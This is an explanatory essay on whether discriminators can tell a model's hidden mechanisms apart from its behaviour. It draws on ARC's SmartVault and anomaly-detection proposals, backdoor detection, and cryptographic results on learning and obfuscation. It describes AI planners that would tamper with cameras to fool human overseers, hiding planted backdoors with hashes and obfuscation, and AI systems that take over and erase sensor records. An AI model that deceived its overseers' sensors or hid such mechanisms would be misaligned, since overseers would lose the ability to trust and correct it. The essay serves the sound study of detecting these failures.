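# Can a learned discriminator detect a hidden mechanism from a function's input-output behaviour alone?

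## What a discriminator is asked to detect, and what it may see

A function can give the same output for different reasons, just as a smoke alarm makes the same noise for a house fire and for burnt toast. In AI safety research, a discriminator is a program meant to tell these reasons apart. The program it judges is called the predictor, and the reason within the predictor's computation for a particular output is called a mechanism. Like the predictor, the discriminator is usually trained rather than written by hand. Whether it can succeed depends on how much computing time it may use and what information it has, which may be only the predictor's inputs and outputs.

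The question in this form comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical research on AI alignment, roughly the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. Much of the relevant work is older and comes from cryptography and learning theory.

### The diamond and the cameras

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which holds a diamond, a camera and many actuators that can stop a thief. The actuators are too complicated for people to operate, so an AI system operates them. Its central component is a predictor that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show. The system tries many action sequences on the predictor and carries out the one whose forecast footage looks best to human judges, or to a model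 that imitates them.

Some action sequences keep the thief out. Others let the diamond be stolen and put a fake in its place, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. The forecast footage is the same in each case, and the human judges cannot follow the actions, so they can judge only by the footage. If tampering is easier than protecting the diamond, a search for good-looking footage will tend to find tampering. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on them, because a sufficiently sophisticated plan may defeat any fixed set of sensors and because they would rather people did not have to keep adding sensors to guard against their own security system.

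They hope to find evidence of tampering in the predictor's own computation, because the predictor has to compute the effects of tampering to forecast correctly what the camera will show afterwards. As a concrete case, they suppose that the predictor is a Bayes net, a graph of variables with arrows showing which depends on which, and that it forecasts by computing probabilities for all the variables at once. If it forecasts that the camera will show a diamond because a robber will interfere with the camera, the probabilities of some variables must reflect the interference.

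The obvious way to extract this information is to train an extra output, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal, using situations simple enough that people are sure of the answer. But two different reporters would do equally well in this training. The "direct translator" reads the answer off the predictor's variables, while the "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from watching the footage. If people label the training cases correctly, both reporters give the same answers on all of them, so the training data do not favour the honest one, the direct translator. Their answers differ only when the footage would fool a person, and those are the cases where people need the reporter.

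### Flagging an unusual reason

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) did not use a reporter in its next proposal. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge), which Paul Christiano posted on the AI Alignment Forum on 25 November 2022, starts with a set of situations in which the diamond appeared on camera and really was there. π is the explanation, in terms of the predictor's workings, for why it forecast a diamond in those cases. When a new input also yields a forecast of a diamond, one checks whether π explains that forecast too, and raises a flag if it does not. The check needs no description or example of tampering. It assumes only that when tampering leads to the forecast, the reason for the forecast differs from the usual one.

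Suppose π explains that the picture stays the same from frame to frame because light keeps reflecting off an arrangement of atoms that stays in place. If a robber swaps the diamond for a convincing fake between two frames, the picture does not change, but the explanation fails because the original arrangement did not stay in place. Christiano adds that even an atom-for-atom replica would break the explanation. Atoms normally stay in place because they are stable against small disturbances, whereas the swap is an enormous disturbance that someone engineered to end with the same arrangement. He suggests that a robber who somehow kept the diamond on camera for the normal reason would not have stolen it.

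The function f maps inputs to real numbers. One can think of it as a model combined with some property of its output, such as how safe the diamond looks in the forecast. On a trusted data set D, f varies around its average E[f]. Given a new input x*, the task is to determine how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] comes from the reasons that explain the variation on D, and how much comes from new ones. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, while mechanistic anomaly detection looks for inputs that the model handles in an unusual way. The two can give different results because a model may handle a strange input in the usual way, or an ordinary input in an unusual way.

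The same check might catch a model that behaves well in training only because it computes that misbehaviour would gain it nothing there. Mark Xu of ARC said in 2023 on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, that the aim is some guarantee that a system uses the same kinds of reasoning in new conditions as it did in training, because good behaviour in training is otherwise weak evidence about how it will behave elsewhere.

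Smaller examples have the same structure. In the game of life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, a glider is a small pattern that travels diagonally. If one sensor is at position (25, 25) and another is at (75, 75), a glider that passes the first will reach the second exactly 200 steps later. Two unrelated gliders can produce the same pair of readings by coincidence. The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* uses this kind of coincidence to examine how an explanation of a pattern could help detect the pattern's usual cause. For language models, the Alignment Research Center suggests an example in which a model is asked whether at least one of two propositions is true. The model may answer yes because of either proposition, and the answer does not show which.

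All of this depends on a notion of explanation that nobody had made precise. *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), divides the plan into defining what an explanation is, finding explanations for the behaviours that matter, and checking whether a particular instance happened because of a particular explanation. ARC saw finding explanations as the main technical risk and has since shifted its work towards that problem. In 2025 it reorganised its research around a narrower goal, which *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes as understanding a network's outputs better than one can by running it on random inputs. Christiano, who came back to ARC as executive director in 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* that he still expects explanations to help separate the causes of a behaviour, but that ARC has spent little time on this lately because finding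 explanations at all is probably the bottleneck. He also writes that when a model fails, researchers cannot yet tell from its activations (the intermediate values inside the network) that something has gone wrong. The discriminator question that ARC posed is therefore still open in practice.

### The exchange under the post

Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, Christiano's follow-up to the November 2022 proposal, covers the checking step. ARC's working hope was that for any two sufficiently distinct mechanisms, some efficient program can tell them apart. A counterexample would be a function f for which two clearly distinct mechanisms can lead to f(x) = 1 and nobody knows an efficient discriminator. Christiano knew of none, and the closest case he found was the Fermat test, a quick check for prime numbers that a few composite numbers also pass.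 He still gave only about a 20% chance that some formal version of the hope is both true and strong enough to rule out undetected sensor tampering. He reasoned that claims about all circuits are seldom true, and that failing to find counterexamples is weak evidence while "distinct mechanisms" has no definition to test them against.

If no efficient program can recognise tampering, rewarding a model for honest reports of tampering is useless, because there is no such program for training to find. Studying the model's internals would not help either, because the researcher would be looking for the same program. Christiano concedes that this would be a very odd situation, in which the predictor in some sense "doesn't know" whether its forecast shows a real diamond. He thinks it would be just as dangerous whatever one calls it.

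One reader asked in the comments whether f(x) = 1 was supposed to hold for every input or only for some. A reply explained that it holds only for some, and that f can equal 1 for different reasons on different inputs. Given two inputs x₁ and x₂ with f(x₁) = f(x₂) = 1, the discriminator must say whether the reasons are the same. Anyone who already has one trusted input can use the discriminator to test a new one by comparing the two.

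Another commenter asked whether the discriminator gets "the symbolic representation of f, or just its behavior". The commenter thought that if it got only the behaviour, it would be easy to build a counterexample by passing the input through a secret cryptographic hash, which scrambles it beyond recognition, but doubted that this would be fair. In the intended application, f is an AI system's estimate of whether people are getting what they want, and hiding its workings would be like people encrypting their own minds to make the problem harder.

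Christiano answered that the discriminator has access to the computation f carries out, and that the Fermat test is troublesome because this access does not seem to help. He also hoped that the discriminator would be no harder to learn than f. If gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of a network's weights used in most training today, built a tricky secret into f, he was content for it to build the same secret into the discriminator. He therefore did not count obfuscated circuits, programs rewritten so that nobody can understand how they work, as counterexamples.

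This second condition changes the question considerably, because a discriminator might exist mathematically and still be beyond any practical training process. Another commenter separated two claims. The weaker claim is that each model M has some efficient program that takes an input x and identifies the mechanism M uses on it. The stronger claim is that a single efficient method can take any model M and produce such a program. Christiano thought the stronger claim implausible, again because of obfuscated circuits. He proposed an intermediate version in which the method also receives a string of advice about M, and finding the advice must be no harder than learning M was. He admitted that this formulation was not exactly right.

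A discriminator that sees only inputs and outputs therefore faces a harder task than the one ARC set. A hidden mechanism that escapes detection by this discriminator is evidence against ARC's hope only if it also escapes detection by one that can inspect the function's internals.

### Samples, queries, code and the training record

"Sees" can mean several things, and results about one kind of access do not carry over to the others without argument.

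At minimum, a discriminator has random samples, each consisting of an input x drawn from some distribution and its output f(x). It cannot choose the inputs. Suppose a road sign classifier misreads any sign with a small yellow square on it. A thousand ordinary photographs will probably contain no such square, and the samples will then look exactly like those from a classifier without this flaw.

With queries, the discriminator chooses the inputs itself and can use each output to decide what to try next. For example, it could paste shapes onto a photograph of a sign and check whether the output changes, though it would still have to find the right shape. Samples and queries are both black-box access because the discriminator can't see inside f in either case.

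White-box access means having the full description of f, such as its source code, circuit diagram or neural network weights. It includes everything that queries offer, because f can be run on any input, and every intermediate value can also be recorded. These values can reveal differences that no query could. For example, a program that computes x² − y² and one that computes (x − y)(x + y) return the same output for every pair of numbers. Given x = 7 and y = 5, both return 24, but the first program's intermediate values are 49 and 25, while the second's are 2 and 12. How much a reader learns from intermediate values depends on how easy the program is to interpret, and a neural network with billions of weights is hard to interpret.

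A discriminator might also see the record of how training produced the code: the data, their order, the random numbers, and the saved versions of the network. Whether this record adds anything is debatable. ARC holds that the weights "screen off" training. The final weights determine what the network computes, so it should be possible to explain its behaviour fully from the weights and the inputs alone. That claim is about what is possible in principle, and the explanation may still be harder to find without the record. If someone planted the yellow square by adding doctored photographs to the training data, a person with the data could find the photographs, while a person with only the weights might face a long search. Christiano takes an intermediate position by being willing to let the discriminator share a secret with f. The discriminator does not get the record, but it may contain whatever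 the training process had to discover to produce f.

In ARC's setting, the discriminator has trusted examples of the normal mechanism but none of the abnormal one, because people cannot reliably recognise the abnormal cases. In a laboratory experiment, the researchers usually planted the hidden mechanism themselves and can label examples of both kinds, which makes training a discriminator much easier than in ARC's setting.

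### One input or a whole model

A discriminator may have to judge a single input, or judge the model before any suspicious input has appeared. The Alignment Research Center explains the difference using backdoors, which are hidden changes to a model's behaviour that only a rare input, the trigger, activates.

Its version of the experiment trains a model f to do some task on a clean data set and to output large numbers on a separate backdoor set. The detector has access to the clean data. Given an input x* on which f produces a large output, it must determine whether the backdoor was the cause. To make detection hard, Christiano suggests that the defender commit to a method before the attacker decides how to insert the backdoor. He thinks a defender who reliably succeeded under this rule would provide real evidence that mechanisms inside a model are distinguishable.

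Entrants in the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition, judge models "at rest". They receive a model that may contain a backdoor and must either say whether it does or construct a trigger. Christiano expects this to be far harder than recognising an attack in progress. If the trigger is an arbitrary string of n bits, there are 2ⁿ candidates, and a detector that works by trying triggers may have to test a large share of them, whereas a detector that watches inputs as they arrive receives the trigger when the attack happens.

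An operator can know that a model contains a backdoor without knowing which outputs the backdoor caused. Even a detector that works perfectly on each input as it arrives gives no assurance, before deployment, about what the model will do. Detecting cases as they arrive is enough for some uses, because an operator who sees a flag can shut the system down and retrain it on the flagged case. Christiano notes that it would not be enough where a temporary shutdown is itself a catastrophe, or where people cannot work out the right behaviour even for a flagged case.

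### Efficiency and its cryptographic relatives

A discriminator with unlimited time could detect many hidden mechanisms by trying every possible trigger or secret key, so the interesting question concerns efficient discriminators. In theoretical computer science, a program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem size n. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method is efficient because it takes about n² steps, while trying every n-bit key is inefficient because it takes up to 2ⁿ steps. For n = 128, n² is 16,384 and 2ⁿ is about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A machine testing a trillion keys a second would need about ten billion billion years to try that many. Strictly, this definition applies only to families of problems that grow without limit, so for a single network of fixed size one has to count the actual steps.

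Two sources of data are computationally indistinguishable if no efficient program can tell which of them a sample came from noticeably better than by guessing. More exactly, let D be an efficient program that outputs 0 or 1. The probability that D outputs 1 may differ between the two sources, but for every such D, the difference must shrink faster than 1/nᶜ for every fixed power c as n grows. A fair coin and a coin that lands heads 51% of the time fail this condition. They are almost impossible to tell apart from one toss, but a program that counts heads over 40,000 tosses can identify the coin correctly about 98% of the time.

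One pair of sources that plausibly meets the condition is a generator that stretches a random 128-bit seed into a 256-bit string, and a sequence of 256 fair coin tosses. The generator can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible strings, so an observer with unlimited time could list them all, check whether a given string is on the list, and almost never be wrong about its source. If the generator is good, no efficient observer does noticeably better than chance.

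To apply the definition to mechanisms, let source A supply inputs on which f outputs 1 for the normal reason, and let source B supply inputs on which it outputs 1 for the abnormal reason. Each source also supplies any other information the access rules allow. If the two sources are indistinguishable, then by definition no efficient discriminator beats guessing by a noticeable margin. The result can depend on the access rules, since two mechanisms may be indistinguishable from inputs and outputs alone but easy to tell apart when the discriminator also sees intermediate values.

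A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to undo. Given f(x) for a random x, an efficient program has only a negligible chance of finding any input that f maps to the same value. Multiplication of large primes is the usual candidate. Computing 53 × 61 = 3,233 is easy, but recovering 53 and 61 from 3,233 takes some trial and error, and for primes of several hundred digits no efficient method is known on ordinary computers. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but most of cryptography depends on the assumption that they do. A one-way function can still reveal part of its input. If f is one-way, so is the function that takes a pair (x, y) and returns f(x) along with y unchanged, even though this output includes half of the input.

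Hiding everything takes something stronger, a pseudorandom function. This is a family of functions F, one for each secret key k, such that an efficient observer who does not know k cannot tell F with key k from a truly random function, even by choosing queries. A truly random function here returns 128 fresh random bits for each new query and repeats its answer if the query recurs. Two queries are enough to tell F(x) = k ⊕ x from such a function, where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. Each answer on its own looks random, but if the observer queries 0 and 1 and combines the answers with ⊕, the key cancels and the result is always 1. With a truly random function, that would happen once in 2¹²⁸ trials. Constructions that have withstood such attacks for decades are in everyday use. Cryptographers can also build a pseudorandom function from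 any one-way function, and if either exists, the other does too.

The guarantee holds only while the key stays secret. An observer who has the code of F with k written into it can compute F(1) and compare it with the answer to the query 1 to tell whether the answers come from F.

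## A hashed function with two reasons for the same output

The commenter who asked what the discriminator gets to see also offered a function meant to defeat any discriminator limited to behaviour. Its core is a function g that takes two whole numbers, y and z, and outputs 1 when y = y·z and 0 otherwise. The equation rearranges to y(1 − z) = 0, which is true when y = 0 or z = 1. For example, g(0, 23) = 1 because zero times anything is zero, and g(13, 1) = 1 because multiplying by one changes nothing.

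The predictor f takes an input x, hashes it with a function H that the discriminator does not know, splits the result into a pair (y, z), and outputs g(y, z). The commenter used the hash to conceal y and z because anyone who can see them can tell which reason applies. A tiny change to x produces an unrelated pair, so inspecting x gives no hint of y and z.

In the commenter's first version, y and z could be enormous. Pairs with y = 0 or z = 1 would then be so rare that an AI system searching for an input with f(x) = 1 would never find one. The commenter's remedy was to keep only the last five binary digits of each number. That leaves whole numbers from 0 to 31, and 32 × 32 = 1,024 possible pairs:

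| Pair | How many | Output of g | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = 0, z ≠ 1 | 31 | 1 | y = 0 |
| y ≠ 0, z = 1 | 31 | 1 | z = 1 |
| y = 0, z = 1 | 1 | 1 | both |
| y ≠ 0, z ≠ 1 | 961 | 0 | – |

The multiplication here is ordinary. If the program kept only the last five binary digits of the product, 16 × 3 = 48 would become 16, and pairs like (16, 3) would give 1 for a third reason.

If H spreads its results evenly over the pairs, 63 inputs in every 1,024 give the output 1, or about 6%. Finding one by random search takes about 16 tries on average, not the thousand or so that the commenter guessed. Among 10,240 random inputs, the expected number with output 1 is 630, of which 310 have only y = 0, 310 have only z = 1 and 10 have both.

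In SmartVault terms, y = 0 means the diamond is safe and z = 1 means someone has tampered with the camera. A planner that tries inputs until f outputs 1 will choose tampering about half the time. On the pair (0, 1), the diamond is safe and the camera is compromised. ARC's check would not flag this pair, because the usual reason accounts for the output. Inputs with exactly one reason for the output are harder, and the discriminator must label each one correctly as "y = 0" or "z = 1".

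### Swapping the reasons

Suppose first that H is a truly random function, so that for every possible x, H(x) is drawn uniformly from the 1,024 pairs and then fixed. The discriminator cannot do better than random guessing, even with unlimited queries to f and unlimited computation. The proof is short.

We can match each of the 31 pairs that have only y = 0 with one of the 31 that have only z = 1, for example (0, 0) with (1, 1), and (0, k) with (k, 1) for every k from 2 to 31. A second predictor, f′, computes H(x), swaps the result for its partner if it has one, and then applies g. Both partners give the output 1, so f′ and f agree on every input. But wherever f outputs 1 for a single reason, f′ outputs 1 for the other reason. If H(x) = (0, 23), then f outputs 1 because y = 0, while f′ turns the pair into (23, 1) and outputs 1 because z = 1.

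H followed by the exchange is also a random function, exactly as likely to be drawn as H. A discriminator that sees only inputs and outputs receives the same information about f and f′, even if it sees the output for every input. It therefore gives the same answer for both, which is right for one and wrong for the other, so on average it is right exactly half the time.

Labelled examples, even a million of them, don't help the discriminator judge a new input. The exchange reverses every label, so the true label of even one input is enough to tell f from f′. But the exchange can also be made at a single input. Let x* be the new input that the discriminator has to judge, and change H only at x*. All the outputs and the labels of the examples stay the same, but the label of x* flips. The altered H is again exactly as likely as the original, so the discriminator still has a one in two chance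 of being right. A neural network trained on the 620 single-reason inputs from the sample above might memorise them all and score 100% in training, but it would then score about 50% on new inputs.

In Christiano's version of the task, the discriminator receives two inputs and must say whether f outputs 1 for the same reason on both. This version also needs the exchange at a single input. Exchanging everywhere would flip both labels and leave the answer unchanged, whereas exchanging at only one of the two inputs would change it.

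f and f′ have the same input-output table but opposite mechanisms, so the table does not determine the mechanism. A third program could store the table and look up each x in it. It would never compute a y or a z, so neither reason would apply to it. Why the output on x was 1 therefore depends on which program produced it.

Black-box discriminators can still succeed on other functions, but only with help from something besides the table. Suppose H did no scrambling and x were the five digits of y followed by the five digits of z. A program with the reasons swapped would still have the same table. But after a handful of labelled examples, a learner would find that the label "y = 0" goes with inputs that start with five zeros, and it could correctly apply this rule to new inputs. The examples help because a simple rule connects the inputs to the labels, and a random H removes every such rule.

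### A short secret key

No real predictor could contain a truly random H, because with 128-bit inputs it would have to store ten bits for each of 2¹²⁸ inputs. A practical version replaces H with a pseudorandom function Hₖ that has a secret 128-bit key k. The whole predictor is then a few lines of code and the key.

This substitution changes what an unlimited discriminator can do. There are only 2¹²⁸ keys, so altering Hₖ at the single input x* almost certainly gives a function that is not Hₖ′ for any other key k′, and the swapping argument no longer applies. A discriminator that knows the general form of the hash, but not the key, can query f on 1,000 random inputs and then try every key, discarding those that give a wrong output. Two unrelated keys agree on a random input about 88% of the time, mostly because both give 0, so a wrong key survives 1,000 comparisons with a probability of about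 2⁻¹⁷⁷. If wrong keys behave like unrelated random functions, the chance that any of them survives is below one in a hundred trillion. The discriminator then finds the reason by computing Hₖ(x*) with the remaining key. This method needs no labelled examples, but no physical computer has time to try up to 2¹²⁸ keys. The commenter imagined that the hash algorithm was secret too, which only lengthens the search, because the text of the algorithm acts as part of the key.

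The barrier remains for an efficient discriminator. The proof turns any successful discriminator into an attack on the pseudorandom function. Suppose D labels new inputs correctly with probability ½ + ε. An attacker is given a black box that contains either Hₖ or a truly random function, and must determine which. Whenever D queries an input, the attacker puts it into the box, gets a pair (y, z), and gives D the value g(y, z), along with the label if labelled examples are allowed. The attacker then draws fresh inputs until the box returns a pair with a single reason, which takes about 17 draws, and asks D to label the input that produced it.

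If the box holds a random function, D is right exactly half the time, by the swapping argument. If it holds Hₖ, D is right with probability ½ + ε. The attacker saw the pair and knows the true label, so it can check D's answer and guess "Hₖ" when D is right and "random" when D is wrong. This beats chance by a margin proportional to ε. Since Hₖ is pseudorandom, no efficient attacker can beat chance by a noticeable margin, so ε must be negligible.

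The argument needs the hash to be pseudorandom. A hash that is only hard to invert might not be enough, because such functions can have regularities that let the outputs for some inputs reveal information about the outputs for others. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, in *How to Construct Random Functions* (1986), give the example of RSA, a widely used encryption function. Anyone who knows the RSA decryptions of two numbers can multiply them to get the decryption of the product. If the hash had a similar regularity, a discriminator might work out the label of a new input from two old ones. Their construction hides all such regularities from any efficient observer.

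### Limits on learning from examples and queries

The same barrier appears in learning theory, where the task is usually to predict an unknown function's outputs rather than the reasons for them. For a discriminator given labelled examples, the two tasks are the same, because the rule that labels each input is itself an unknown function.

Goldreich and colleagues open their paper with a challenge from Alan Turing. He had written a small program for a computer in Manchester that took one sixteen-figure number and returned another, and he defied anyone to predict its output for an untried number from its earlier outputs. The paper turns this challenge into an exam. An efficient algorithm queries a function f at inputs of its choice, then picks a new input x and loses access to the function. It is given f(x) and a random string, in random order, and must identify which is f(x). For functions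 that are easy to select by a key and easy to compute, Goldreich and colleagues prove that the functions are pseudorandom if and only if no efficient algorithm answers correctly noticeably more than half the time.

They compare prediction with physics in which the laws of nature are simple, the physicist can choose the experiments, and an approximate answer will do. If one-way functions exist, the algorithm fails the exam even with all three advantages. The discriminator in the hashed example is in the same position, since the code is short, it can query freely, and a success rate slightly above one half would count.

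Kearns and Valiant, in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (1994), read the earlier result as showing that some functions with small circuits are not efficiently learnable, and they looked for the simplest functions for which this holds. They treated an eavesdropper on encrypted messages as a learner. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt, but only the holder of a private key can decrypt. The eavesdropper can therefore produce as many labelled examples of decryption as she likes by choosing numbers and encrypting them.

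A toy version of RSA encrypts x by cubing it and taking the remainder on division by 33. The number 4 becomes 31, because 64 = 33 + 31, and 5 becomes 26, because 125 = 99 + 26. The learner receives encrypted numbers, each labelled by whether the original was even or odd, so 31 comes with "even" and 26 with "odd". Kearns and Valiant show that if 33 is replaced by a modulus of several hundred digits, a learner that predicts these labels even slightly better than by guessing could decrypt entire RSA messages. They draw on an earlier proof that finding the last binary digit of the original number is as hard as finding all of its digits.

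A predictor with two mechanisms is easy to build on this basis. It decrypts its input with a private key stored in its code, follows one route if the hidden number is even and another if it is odd, and outputs 1 in either case. Unless RSA is breakable, no number of labelled examples would be enough to train a useful black-box discriminator for it, even though anyone with the public key can produce unlimited labelled examples.

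Kearns and Valiant contrast this situation with the one-time pad, a form of encryption in which the two parties share a long table of random bits and use each bit once. An eavesdropper without the table learns nothing however long she computes, but Kearns and Valiant do not consider this a fair learning problem because there is no compact rule to learn. Decryption with a short private key is fair because a small circuit can compute it. In the hashed function, a truly random H is like the one-time pad, while Hₖ, like decryption with a short key, has a compact rule that no efficient learner can find.

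A larger or more flexible discriminator does not get round the problem, because the limits that Kearns and Valiant prove hold whatever form the learner's answer takes. They apply to neural networks, decision trees and anything else that runs efficiently. They hold even when the function to be learned is quite simple, such as a threshold circuit of constant depth, which is a simplified kind of neural network. Flexibility does help with some other learning problems. For example, finding a rule of the form "a and b, or else c and d" from examples is computationally hard if the learner must write its answer in the same form, but an efficient method exists if it may use a richer one.

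Choosing the queries makes some of these targets easier to learn. A finite automaton is a machine that reads a string one symbol at a time and keeps track only of which of a fixed number of states it is in. A learner can learn such automata efficiently if it can choose which strings to ask about, but learning them from random examples alone is as hard as breaking RSA. Angluin and Kharitonov, in *When Won’t Membership Queries Help?* (1991), show that under the same cryptographic assumptions, Boolean formulas and constant-depth threshold circuits remain hard to learn even when the learner can choose its queries.

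Angluin and Kharitonov's proof uses encryption that stays secure even if an attacker can have messages of her choice decrypted before she receives the one she must break. Each decryption request serves as a query, so an efficient learner could be used to break the encryption. They credit Valiant with the earlier result for general circuits, which he obtained from pseudorandom functions.

These theorems concern the worst case. They rule out an efficient method that learns every function in a class from every source of examples, but they don't establish how hard the labels are to learn for a network trained on photographs or text.

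### With the code in hand

A discriminator with white-box access can easily tell which reason produced the output. It runs the first step of f to get H(x), then reads the numbers y and z from the ten binary digits that f keeps. If the digits are 00000 10111, then y = 0 and z = 23, so the reason is y = 0. If they are 01101 00001, then y = 13 and z = 1, so the reason is z = 1. This takes slightly less work than running f, and the discriminator can do it without understanding H.

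A discriminator could learn the rule by itself if its training examples included these intermediate values. There are only 62 single-reason pairs, and about 290 random labelled examples would cover them all on average. In ARC's setting, all the trusted examples are of the normal kind, so y is 0 in each of them. The discriminator could learn this and flag any new input on which f outputs 1 and y is not 0.

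The key k would work as well as the code, because someone who knows it and the form of the hash can compute Hₖ(x) from x alone. So a small and fast discriminator for f exists, namely a program with k written into it, but no efficient procedure can find that program from f's behaviour. The example therefore does not refute ARC's hope that every pair of distinct mechanisms has an efficient discriminator. If H were truly random, a discriminator that worked from x alone would have to contain a table about as large as the one for H.

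### Nobody encrypts the world

The commenter objected that people have no reason to encrypt their minds, so an unguessable hash is the wrong problem to solve. The limits on learning make this objection stronger. Suppose nobody wrote Hₖ into f, and training had to learn it from input-output examples. A model that always answers 0 is right on about 94% of random inputs. No efficient training process could produce a model that does noticeably better on new inputs, because such a model could be used to tell Hₖ from a random function. A predictor that gets the outputs right must therefore have acquired the hash in some other way, for instance from a programmer who knew the key. If training did find the key, Christiano would let the discriminator contain it too.

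Behaviour may not be enough even when nobody has encrypted anything. Two programs can have the same input-output table but different mechanisms without anyone meaning to hide the difference, and a black-box discriminator then depends on clues in the inputs. In the SmartVault, the inputs include the planned actions. People can see these plans but cannot follow them, and a learner might well discover that plans which move a certain actuator near the camera tend to involve tampering. The cryptographic results do not establish how often such clues exist or whether they would carry over from the simple plans that people can label to the complicated ones that they cannot. In his post for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano finds it hard to imagine a human rebellion today that succeeds and leaves no trace. He also worries that AI systems that had taken over could erase whatever the sensors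 had recorded.

The objection also assumes that nobody planted the hidden mechanism deliberately. Someone who plants a backdoor in a model wants to hide it and can use cryptography to do so. If the discriminator reads the code, they would have to obfuscate the program as well as scramble the inputs, so that nobody who has the program can pick out y and z.

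## Obfuscated circuits and what code reveals beyond behaviour

In the hashed function, anyone with the code can stop the program halfway and read off y and z. Preventing this would require rewriting the program so that it still computes f but has no readable halfway point. An obfuscator is a program that does this rewriting automatically. If an obfuscator could ensure that reading the code teaches no more than querying the function, a white-box discriminator would lose all its advantage over a black-box one.

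### The virtual black box

Programmers have long obfuscated code by hand, sometimes for sport. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010) reproduces the winner of a 1998 contest for unreadable programs, a block of punctuation that translates between text and Morse code. The paper also describes how Diffie and Hellman, who had no working example of public-key encryption when they proposed it, suggested making one by obfuscation. They suggested taking an ordinary encryption program with a secret key inside, compiling it into machine code too confusing for anyone to extract the key, and publishing the result.

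In work first announced in 2001, Barak and colleagues asked whether any method could do this for every program. Their obfuscator O must turn a circuit C into a new circuit O(C) that computes the same function and is at most polynomially larger. O(C) must also be a "virtual black box", which means that anything that can be efficiently computed from O(C) could also be efficiently computed from queries to C. More exactly, for any efficient program A that reads O(C) and answers yes or no, there must be an efficient simulator S that is given only the size of C and can query C. For every C, the probabilities that A and S answer yes may differ only by a negligible amount.

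Limiting A's output to a yes or no makes the condition as easy as possible to meet, so a proof that no obfuscator meets it is as strong as possible. If A could print longer answers, the condition would fail immediately, because A could print O(C) itself. O(C) is a working copy of the program, and no observer could produce a working copy of a pseudorandom function from queries alone.

### A program that tests other programs

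The impossibility proof uses two small programs that share two secret random 128-bit strings, α and β. The lock, L, outputs β if its input is α and a string of zeros otherwise. The tester, T, takes another program's code as input, runs it on α, and outputs 1 if the result is β and 0 otherwise. T stops the run after a fixed number of steps, in case the code never finishes. The proof also uses a dummy program, Z, which outputs the same string of zeros on every input.

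Suppose a reader receives O(L) and O(T), the obfuscated copies of L and T. The reader can feed the code of O(L) into O(T) without understanding either program. Obfuscation preserves what programs compute, so O(T) runs O(L) on α, gets β and outputs 1. If the reader receives O(Z) in place of O(L), the same procedure outputs 0, unless β is all zeros. The reader can therefore almost always tell the lock from the dummy, however thoroughly the obfuscator has scrambled them.

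An observer who can only make queries has no code to feed into T. She can try inputs on the lock, but every input except α returns zeros. She can also write her own programs and give them to T, but T outputs 1 only for a program that turns α into β, and she knows neither string. Each attempt has about one chance in 2¹²⁸, so a trillion attempts succeed with a probability of about 3 in 10²⁷. Any simulator S must therefore answer yes about equally often for the lock and the dummy, while the reader answers yes to one and no to the other. No S can match the reader in both cases, so O is not a virtual black box.

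This shows that nobody can safely obfuscate the two programs side by side. To get the same result for a single program, Barak and colleagues combine the lock L and the tester T into one program, with an extra input bit that selects which one runs. Anyone who has the combined code can fix this bit at 0 to get code for the lock and at 1 to get code for the tester, and then proceed as before.

Circuits raise a further difficulty because a circuit has a fixed number of input wires, and the code of the whole obfuscated circuit may be too long to fit into the tester's half. The solution is a tester that processes the code one gate at a time. It gives out the bits of α in encrypted form, applies any single logic gate to encrypted bits and returns the encrypted result. If it receives encrypted bits that decrypt to β, it returns α. A reader who has the lock's circuit can have the tester apply each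 of its gates in turn, starting from the encrypted α, and obtain an encrypted β. Someone without the circuit does not know which gates to request. The encryption requires a one-way function, but the final theorem does not need to assume that one exists, because an efficient obfuscator would itself provide one.

Barak and colleagues strengthen the result by adding a part that, on input α, outputs the full code of the tester and a third secret, γ. Anyone who has a program that computes the same function, however it is written, can then recover the entire original source code. To someone who can only query the function, γ looks like random bits. The obfuscator fails even if it has unlimited running time and only one bit to hide. Under standard assumptions such as the hardness of factoring, the result holds even for threshold circuits of constant depth, the simplified neural networks that also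 appear in the limits on learning.

For some functions, then, the code reveals more than any feasible number of queries. But the example gives little reason to expect that code would help a discriminator find a real backdoor. The lock is in effect a backdoored version of the dummy, with α as the trigger. The tester reveals the backdoor, and someone planting a backdoor would have no reason to supply a tester. Barak and colleagues call their counterexample somewhat contrived, and they leave open whether a narrower class of useful programs can be obfuscated.

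At the other extreme, an observer can learn some functions completely from queries. She can then write her own program for such a function, so she would learn nothing more about what it computes by reading the original code.

### Does code help with ordinary questions?

By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can read an arbitrary program and decide any property of the function it computes, apart from properties that hold for every such function or for none. The theorem applies to programs that may run forever. A circuit always finishes, so one can decide any property of its function by running it on all 2ⁿ inputs, where n is the number of input bits. Barak and colleagues conjectured that an efficient version of the theorem still holds for circuits. Under their conjecture, if an efficient algorithm can decide a property of the function from the circuit, then an efficient algorithm can also decide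 it from queries and a bound on the circuit's size. For example, one can easily decide from a circuit whether it outputs 0 when every input bit is 0, and a single query is also enough.

The lock and tester do not refute this conjecture, because the reader's method has to work only on programs from one special family, while the conjecture concerns methods that give the right answer on every circuit. The corresponding conjecture for a restricted family of circuits is false if one-way functions exist. The restricted question is arguably the one that matters for a discriminator, which only has to work on the models that some training process produces.

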